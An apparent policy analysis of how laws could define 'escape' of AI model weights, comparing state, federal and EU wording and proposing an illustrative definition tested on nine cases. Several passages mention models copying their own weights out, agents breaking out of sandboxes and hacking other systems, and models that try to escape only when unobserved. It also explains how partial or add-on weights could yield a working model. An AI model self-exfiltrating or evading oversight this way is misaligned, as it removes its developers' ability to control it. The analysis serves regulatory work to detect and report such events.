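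Access is also much more common than copying. If a rule equated them, investigators would end up looking for outside copies that mostly don't exist. A developer that can't account for some access to its full weights has good reason to report it early, but the report should make clear that nobody knows whether a copy left the developer's systems.

### What the holder of a partial copy can do

Developers usually store a large model as many separate files, called shards. Suppose a model is split into 40 equal shards and a thief gets one. The thief has 2.5% of the weights and can't run the model, because producing even one word requires calculations with weights from all the shards. The shard may reveal the model's dimensions and some details of its design.

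The value of a shard depends on what else the thief has. Someone with 39 of the 40 is much closer to having a working model. Models often keep working after losing a few middle layers, especially with some retraining. If only the last layer is missing, the thief could probably reconstruct it by using the other layers to compute its inputs and comparing those with the answers from the developer's public service.

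A checkpoint saved early in training contains a full set of weights, but the model it produces is weak. Such a checkpoint is mainly useful for saving its holder part of the cost of training. If the computing for a training run cost $78 million, as reported for GPT-4, a checkpoint from 80% of the way through would save a rival about $62 million, provided the rival had suitable data and could finish the training. A late checkpoint may date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which would make it more useful to a criminal than the finished version.

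Someone with a low-precision copy of a model can't recover the original weights but doesn't need them, because a model normally works almost as well at 4 bits per weight. The leaked copy of Mistral's model was compressed, so a definition that required an exact copy would exclude one of the few well-known leaks.

A small add-on is the most awkward case. Companies often customize a public model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table in the model with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights, training produces two thin tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192. The software multiplies them to get a table of the original size, then adds it to the original. The two thin tables hold 262,144 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original.

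Anyone who steals the add-on can download the public model and combine the two. For example, Moonshot released the full weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At 16 bits per weight, they would occupy 5.6 terabytes and take more than 12 hours to transfer at a gigabit per second. An add-on a thousandth of that size would take about 45 seconds. After combining it with the public weights, the thief would have the customer's entire model, although nearly all of it was already public. If Fireworks' "incomplete models" included files like these, they may have lacked only the parts that anyone could download for free.

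An encrypted file is useless without its key if the encryption is sound. But the holder can keep the file and wait for the key to leak or for someone to find a flaw in the encryption. Changing the key after a theft doesn't help, because the old key still opens the stolen file. The developer has to guard or destroy the old key and every backup of it. If a thief takes the file in January and the key in March, the thief doesn't have a usable model until March.

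### Share of the parameters or a working model

One possible test is the share of the model's parameters that an outsider holds. A developer can apply it easily by counting the files that left, without running anything. A threshold of, say, half the parameters would exclude a single shard and include a compressed copy.

The other test is whether the holder can rebuild a working model.

| What the outsider holds | Share of the parameters | Can the holder get a working model? |
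|---|---|---|
| One of 40 equal shards | 2.5% | No |
| An early checkpoint | 100% | Yes, but a weak one |
| A 4-bit version | 100%, less precisely | Yes |
| An add-on for a public model | Often under 1% | Yes, with the public model |
| An encrypted file without the key | 100%, but unreadable | No |

A test based on the share of parameters taken gives the wrong result for both the add-on and the encrypted file. Lawmakers could fix this by counting only readable parameters and excluding public ones, so that the thief with the add-on would have 100% of the secret weights. But attackers who knew the threshold could still avoid triggering a report by stealing the weights in smaller portions over several months, unless the rule required related losses to be counted together.

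The working-model test better reflects why people worry about lost weights, but it needs a limit on cost, because a rival with enough money and data can build a working model without any of the lost weights. A sensible limit might be a small fraction of the original training cost. The test also needs a standard for "working", since an early checkpoint may write fluent sentences but have none of the abilities that made the finished model dangerous.

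Neither test removes the uncertainty about what else a thief has. A developer that has lost 20 of a model's 40 shards doesn't know whether someone took the other 20 last year. It would be safer to assume the thief can get anything public and has anything stolen in earlier incidents, unless there is good evidence otherwise. Both tests give the same result for most losses of complete, unencrypted files, so the harder cases shouldn't delay a report of an obvious one.

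### Export control and the legal border

Weights can also legally count as exported without leaving the developer's machines. The US Commerce Department's export rules cover both sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under these rules.

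A release normally has to reveal something. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor potential access is necessarily a release. A foreign engineer who could open the weights but never does so has probably not received an export. Harvard Law Review concludes that actual access to weights probably is a release. A company could object that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and that weights are more like object code because a computer can run them but nobody can learn much by looking at them.

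In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It was part of a larger rule, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, that also restricted chips. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, so the control on weights never took practical effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a policy of non-enforcement, which is weaker than a formal repeal.

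The department went further in a letter to Anthropic dated June 12, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a license before any export of its models Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including any deemed export, to any "foreign person" anywhere. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies of the letter, and their accounts appear in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

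Lutnick's order covered the "models", not their weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control but notes that they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model through its API. A control on the weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but to hardly any customers. It might also have kept out researchers who could fix the problem that worried the government, a reported way around Fable's safeguards.

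To apply export controls to a model's customers, the government had to treat using the model as receiving an export. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

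The government's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers to a foreign company gives away some of the technology if the company can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is unlikely to succeed, because engineers can also work backward from object code to source code, though with difficulty, and the rules don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export.

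No court had settled the question before the controls ended. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued in late June. On June 26, Lutnick exempted selected organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

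Export and escape overlap less than one might expect. The table assumes a model whose weights are subject to export control.

| Event | Do the weights leave the controlled environment? | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies the weights to its own servers in Ireland | No | Yes |
| A foreign engineer in California studies the weights with permission | No | Probably |
| A customer in Canada gets an answer through the API | No | Disputed |
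| An American steals a copy and keeps it in Texas | Yes | No |

The first two events could be illegal without a license, even though the developer keeps full control of every copy. In the last event, the developer loses control completely, but no export occurs unless the thief sends the copy abroad or shares it with a foreign national.

Under US rules, sending a properly encrypted file abroad generally isn't an export, as long as it stays encrypted the whole way and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries. But knowingly giving a foreign national the key can require the same license as giving them the contents.

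## Writing a definition that can be applied

Several areas of law that predate AI models deal with something harmful getting beyond its keeper's control: US rules on dangerous pathogens, nuclear material accounting, data-breach law, and an old English rule about dangerous things on land. Each contributes part of a workable definition of escape, but none fully fits model weights, often because copying the weights leaves the original where it was.

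### Pathogens

US laboratories that keep the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, must tell the government about a theft, a loss or a release. A theft means someone took the agent, a loss means the laboratory can't account for it, and a release means a worker was exposed to it or it got past the primary barriers that should contain it. The laboratory must give notice immediately and file a written form within seven days. It must report a theft or loss even if it later recovers the agent or works out who was responsible.

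"Loss" is the most useful of these terms for AI, because a laboratory can report a loss without knowing what happened. A developer that finds its weights on a file-sharing site needs a word like that, and "escape" in New York's 2025 list may have been meant to serve this purpose. The pathogen rules also require laboratories to report a release into the room, even when the agent is still in the building. Lawmakers could similarly require developers to report sandbox escapes under a separate name, which wouldn't imply that any weights have left the developer's systems.

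Germs also resemble weights in that a thief can make more of them. Because a small sample of germs is enough to grow any amount, the rules set no minimum for living agents, but they exempt small quantities of toxins, which can't reproduce. Weights fall between the two, because anyone with a complete copy can make more, but nobody can reproduce a model from a fortieth of its weights.

The comparison doesn't hold for detecting a loss. A laboratory can discover one by counting its vials, but a theft of model weights can leave all of the developer's files in place, so counting them might not reveal it.

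### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a figure for how much material matters. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors also calculate how much material a plant can't explain:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

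Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 60 and finds 89 at the end. It should have 90, so 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. Plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments aren't exact, so there could be a shortfall without theft. Inspectors compare the shortfall with the normal measurement error. If that error has a standard deviation of half a kilogram, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall of a kilogram or more about 2% of the time.

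The shortfalls can be large. In 2003 Japan said that about 206 kilograms of plutonium, more than 25 significant quantities, was unaccounted for at its Tokai reprocessing plant after it had operated for a quarter of a century. Japan later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, and no evidence of theft emerged. The rule for US plants is stricter when the case is clear, and they must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft.

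A definition of escape can borrow two ideas from this system. The first is a threshold based on what the holder could make. Small losses have to be added together toward that threshold, since eight thefts of one kilogram are as bad as one theft of eight kilograms. The second is that an unexplained discrepancy can be reportable before anyone knows the cause.

But the formula doesn't work for weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the closing stock unchanged and the shortfall at zero. The nearest substitute is counting reads of the files. Suppose a developer's storage logs show enough data leaving the weight store for 45 full copies in one day, but its servers loaded the model only 44 times. The extra read is the closest equivalent to missing plutonium. This count can still miss a theft, because a server that already has the weights in memory can send out a copy without reading the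 files again.

### Personal data

Data-breach laws deal with copying directly, since someone who steals a customer database normally copies it and leaves the original in place. They differ on whether viewing the data without copying it counts as a breach. California requires a company to notify people when an unauthorized person has acquired their data, or when the company reasonably believes so. New York extended its law to cover unauthorized access in 2019. The law lists viewing or altering the data as signs of access, and downloading it or using it to open fraudulent accounts as signs of acquisition.

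Two federal rules settle doubtful cases with a presumption. The Federal Trade Commission's rule for health apps presumes that anyone who gained unauthorized access to the data also acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence that they didn't or couldn't have. Hospitals and insurers must treat improper access as a breach unless they can show a low probability that it compromised the data. Under both rules, an organization whose logs are too poor to rebut the presumption must treat the incident as a breach. This approach fits the situation of AI developers, who often can't tell whether an intruder who reached the weights also copied them.

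Breach laws also have sensible exceptions. In California, an employee who acquires data in good faith for the company's purposes hasn't caused a breach, provided nobody misuses the data or passes it on. A company generally doesn't have to send notices about encrypted data unless the intruder may have the key, and a definition of escape needs the same exception for encrypted weights.

Breach laws are a poorer model for deciding how much must be taken before the law applies. A thief can use one Social Security number, so these laws have little reason to depend on whether the thief took the whole database, but a thousand weights out of a trillion are no use to anyone. Breach notices also go to people who can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. There is no equivalent step against a stolen model, so a report about weights mainly helps if the government can act on it.

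### *Rylands v Fletcher* and *Read v Lyons*

Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English reservoir case, people who accumulate something dangerous on their land are liable if it escapes and does damage, even if they weren't careless. *Read v Lyons* shows how narrowly judges interpreted the word "escape". In 1942 a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured Read, a government inspector. She didn't allege negligence by the company running the factory. The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had escaped from the factory.

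Escape and harm can occur separately. Read was harmed although nothing had escaped, and a thief who quietly copies a developer's weights causes an escape without harm. The English judges considered escape and harm separately, although a claimant needed both to win, whereas California's SB 53 combines them.

A later case, *Stannard v Gore* (2012), bears on sandbox escapes. A fire at a tire business spread to the neighboring property, but the Court of Appeal held that the dangerous thing itself normally has to escape, and the tires had stayed on the premises. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is much the same, since its weights stay on the developer's server while it acts elsewhere.

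The rule would be a bad model in other respects. An occupier has a defense if a stranger caused the escape. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the occupier of the building wasn't liable for the flood. A similar defense for AI developers would excuse most thefts. Courts also use the rule to award compensation after the damage, so it doesn't need a deadline or a way to deal with incomplete facts.

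### The wording in Congress

Definitions remain unsettled in newer law too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and industry approaches to frontier AI. It found broad agreement on what developers should do but disagreement on key definitions and scope. Several proposals in Congress could add to or replace the state wordings, but none had become law by early December 2026.

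The fullest treatment of weights is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran dated June 23. It would have the Commerce Department decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. The list of what developers of those models would have to report doesn't use the word "escape." It covers unauthorized access to the weights, theft, credible attempts at theft, evidence of exfiltration, and signs that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights on its own.

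Moran's bill addresses completeness by defining model weights as parameters or other internal artifacts "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". A compressed copy would qualify, and an encrypted file without its key probably wouldn't. But the definition sets no limit on cost, and it may exclude large partial copies. If 39 of 40 files aren't sufficient to run the model, someone who steals those 39 arguably hasn't stolen "model weights".

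Other phrases need rewording. The bill covers attempted theft of weights "that the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining". The drafters presumably meant that the attempt had a credible prospect of obtaining the weights. The passage on models ends with "outside of a testing environment", which could describe where the model is when it acts or where the weights end up. On the first reading, a model that tried to copy itself out during a test wouldn't meet that part of the definition.

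The bill also covers near misses, where only luck prevented an incident. Suppose an intruder starts copying the weights to a rented machine, but its disk fills up before the copy finishes. The developer would have to report this if a successful theft would have posed a serious national security or public safety risk. If the developer's own limit on outgoing data had stopped the transfer, the near-miss item wouldn't apply, though the item on attempted theft still might.

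The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, copies SB 53's wording on weight access, modification and exfiltration but leaves out the harm condition. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), leaves out the bill's reference to "modification".

| Question | AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
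|---|---|---|
| Is access enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Do failed attempts at theft count? | Yes, if credible | Not by name |
| Does the item on weights mention models that act for themselves? | Yes | No |
| How much of the model must be involved? | Enough to reproduce or use it | Not specified |
| Does anyone have to get hurt? | No | No |
| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |

The FRONTIER Act separately covers "loss of control" of a model, without defining the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, takes it to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, and urges the sponsors to write that reading into the bill. It also warns that mandatory reports could leave developers with models that try to escape only when nobody is watching. The analysis shows how "loss of control" could become as ambiguous as "escape". A sandbox escape may well deserve a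 report within 72 hours, but developers shouldn't have to infer that from an undefined phrase.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion in the first week of December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hasn't formally joined. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but the July bill would have displaced the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If a federal law leaves those state laws in place, a developer might have to apply two definitions to the same missing copy.

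The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This responds more directly to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face than any definition of escape, because it covers what the model did regardless of where its weights were. Representative Sara Jacobs had that kind of event in mind when she introduced the outline. Her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her complaining of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

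A House "kill switch" bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including the weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*. Companies would have to keep an extra copy of a model just involved in an incident, and perhaps hand it to the government. A definition of escape has to exclude that transfer but still apply if the investigators then lose control of the copy.

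### An illustrative definition

The wording below is an illustration and is not taken from any statute or bill. It keeps the word "escape" because laws have used it, but gives it one meaning.

An escape of model weights occurs when a usable copy of a covered model's secret weights is outside the controlled environment without the developer's permission. For this purpose:

1. Weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, at any precision, including versions saved during training and add-ons. They stop being secret when the developer publishes them under its own written release procedure.
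2. The controlled environment is the machines, accounts and premises, owned or rented, that the developer has listed in advance and on which it decides who can read or copy the weights.
3. The escape happens when a copy first exists outside that environment. Reading or running the weights inside it is not an escape. Nobody has to suffer harm, and later copies of an escaped copy are part of the same escape.
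4. A copy is usable if it would let someone produce a model about as capable as the original for less than a tenth of what that would cost without the copy. Anything public, and anything from earlier escapes or thefts, counts as available to that person. The developer must treat a readable copy of at least half the secret weights as usable unless it can show otherwise.
5. It doesn't matter who or what moved the copy, or why. The developer must report the cause or causes once it knows them.
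6. If a person or program gained an ability to copy the weights out that the developer hadn't given it, the developer must assume that it did so, unless reliable records show otherwise.
7. The developer must report within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an escape has occurred, including an escape that it must assume under rule 6. A company that hosts the weights must pass such facts to the developer within 24 hours.
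8. A copy is not an escape if the developer approved it in advance and in writing for a named recipient, or if a law required the developer to hand it over. Approval that someone obtained by deceit doesn't count, and neither kind of permission covers anyone to whom the recipient passes the copy. A misdirected copy is not an escape if reliable records show that the developer deleted it before any outsider read it.

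### The reasons for each choice

The definition covers only weights because know-how is much harder to track, and no developer could say within 72 hours whether it had leaked. The EU's code of practice also covers a model's "associated assets", and people who guard research know-how would probably want to protect training code and algorithms too. A rival might value those more than the weights of an aging model.

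Developers may object to the list of approved places because they start and stop servers constantly, but they could list accounts, data centers and contracts instead of individual machines. A regulator might worry that a company would list every employee's laptop so that nothing would count as an escape. The requirement that the developer actually decides who can read each copy guards against this, though someone would have to check. The list also keeps a company from approving a leak after it happens.

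Release procedures have the same purpose. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team deliberately published the model's weights but skipped a required test, so the release would count as an escape. Advocates of open-weight models could fairly object that this makes a lapse in internal paperwork reportable. The alternative is to treat any employee's publication as the developer's decision, but then it would not count as an escape if a disgruntled engineer posted the weights on the company's own page.

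A definition based on copying will satisfy neither security engineers nor companies. Engineers may say that it's too late once a copy is outside, and that regulators should hear about break-ins. Rule 6 partly addresses this by requiring developers to report when they can't rule out copying. The trade groups that lobbied against SB 53's early reporting rules would object that the definition doesn't require harm. They are reasonably concerned about too many reports, but the definition already excludes access without copying, useless fragments and brief mistakes that nobody exploited, and none of these exclusions depends on what a thief does next.

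The completeness rule is the hardest to write. GPT-4's training reportedly used $78 million of computing. If we assume for simplicity that a rival would have to spend the same to match it, a checkpoint saved 80% of the way through would leave $15.6 million of training to do, a fifth of the full cost, and so wouldn't be usable under the rule. One saved at 95% would leave $3.9 million, or a twentieth, and would be usable. A thief who steals an add-on for a public model needs to spend almost nothing more, so the add-on counts as usable however small it is.

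The rule compares the thief's cost with the cost of matching the model without the copy, not with what the developer originally paid, because training gets cheaper. Once a rival could build an equal model from scratch for a tenth of the original cost, a test based on the original cost would count any stolen fragment as usable.

The choice of a tenth is a judgment, as is the rule about half the weights. The nuclear threshold at least starts from the physics of bombs, while nobody has measured how much each additional file adds to the value of a stolen model. A legislature more worried about state rivals than about criminals could choose a quarter, which would include the checkpoint saved at 80%. Developers would object that they can't estimate any of this in three days, so the half rule lets them count files instead.

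A definition can leave out intent, though prosecutors may dislike that, because developers can report the cause later. The AI Incident Reporting Act already requires developers to report any "known or suspected threat actor" and the method of attack, to the extent they know them, and to file further reports as they learn more. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. From those facts alone, a regulator couldn't tell a careless upload from espionage.

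Companies are likely to object most to the presumption in rule 6. If an intruder deleted some logs, a developer could have to report an escape that never happened. Smaller developers would suffer most because they have fewer staff to maintain records. But the presumption gives every developer a reason to keep records that an intruder can't alter, and a report can state that the escape is suspected but not confirmed. The records have to rule out a compressed copy as well as a full-size one. As compression improves, developers will need tighter limits on outgoing data to show that nothing usable left.

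The 72-hour deadline follows New York's, but a week, as in Moran's bill, would also be reasonable. A shorter deadline makes early mistakes more likely. Fireworks, for example, had to revise its first account of the October 2026 intrusion a month later. Developers would be more willing to report early if an honest mistake couldn't hurt them. Moran's bill bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting rules, and the same protection would work well here.

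Approved transfers need an exception because many more outsiders may soon hold copies. The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside companies, and the other two December proposals rely on independent verification organizations. The weights could also leak from any evaluator that receives the files, and rule 8 treats such a leak like any other.

### Nine test cases

The table applies the definition and the older wordings to nine cases. It shows whether the developer would have to report each event as something that happened to the weights, leaving aside other kinds of incident. In every case, the law covers the model and nobody has died or been hurt. The July federal bill is the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

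| Case | New York's 2025 list | SB 53 | July federal bill | EU code | Illustrative definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker takes a full copy | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer who may read the files keeps a private copy | Perhaps | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| An employee uploads the weights to a public site by mistake and deletes them 40 minutes later, before anyone downloads them | Probably not | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
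| An approved researcher reposts a copy for anyone to download | Probably | No | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| A model sends a full copy of itself to an outside machine | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent leaves its sandbox and its weights stay where they were | No | No | No | No | No |
| An intruder uses a stolen password to run the model | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| A thief takes a quarter of the weights from a cloud host | Perhaps | No | Yes | Probably | No |
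| A rival trains its own model on the model's answers | No | No | No | No | No |

SB 53's column is the same in every row because its item on weights covers only incidents involving death or bodily injury. The July federal bill uses the same words without that condition, so comparing the two shows the condition's effect. If a model copied itself out, the incident might still be reportable in California under the separate item on deception.

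New York's 2025 list rarely gives a firm answer, for a different reason. Its six terms cover most ways a developer can lose model weights, but the developer must also have demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A hacker obtaining a full copy of a frontier model would probably be enough evidence. An engineer keeping a copy on a drive at home for convenience might not be, and may not count as theft either. The developer would then have to rely on the undefined word "escape" and guess what might happen to the drive.

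The texts treat the mistaken upload differently because different moments count under each. New York's text lists inadvertent release, so the upload is a listed event from the first minute, though without a download it's hard to see any evidence of increased risk. Under the July federal bill and the EU code, a lawyer could argue that an unauthorized transfer occurred as soon as the files reached the public site. The illustrative definition also treats the copy as outside the controlled environment from the start, but it exempts the developer from reporting because the records show that nobody read the copy. If the site kept no logs, the exception wouldn't apply and the developer would have to report.

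The reposted research copy is hard to classify under the EU code because the code's definition refers to weights leaving secure storage. The researcher's laptop may never have been secure storage, and the developer sent the first copy there willingly. A strict reading would exclude a case like the LLaMA leak, but the code's instruction to interpret its terms by their purpose supports including it. The illustrative definition avoids the question by limiting the developer's permission to the researcher who received the copy.

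Neither the July federal bill nor the EU code explains whether running a model counts as "access" to its weights, so it is unclear whether they cover an intruder who uses a model without copying it. New York's "malicious use" might fit better if the intruder was planning an attack. The illustrative answer would change if the intruder controlled the server and could have copied the files, because the developer would then need records showing that the intruder took no usable copy.

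The illustrative definition is most open to criticism in the case of the quarter copy. A thief has broken into a host and taken a large part of a secret model, and the developer doesn't have to report it. The July federal bill would require a report because the thief plainly had access. The gap is smaller than it looks, since an intruder who could take ten files out of 40 could usually have taken the rest, and the developer would have to show that this didn't happen. If someone later took another ten, the developer would also have to count the first ten, bringing the total to half. A legislature that wanted the first theft reported could add a separate requirement to report serious intrusions, much as US nuclear plants must report attempted thefts.

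No text treats the sandbox escape as a loss of weights, but several might cover it in other ways. The EU code covers serious cyberattacks involving a model. The July federal bill covers loss of control, which would include the escape if the Canary Institute reads that phrase correctly. Moran's bill has the clearest wording of the three. It lists a model's attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems as a separate kind of reportable behavior, with an exception for some behavior that tests deliberately provoke.

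Distillation also falls outside every column, because it creates no new copy of the weights. Drafters can still address it explicitly. A June 2026 amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) does this by listing "extraction or copying of model weights" and "systematic querying" as separate ways in which an AI system might be vulnerable.
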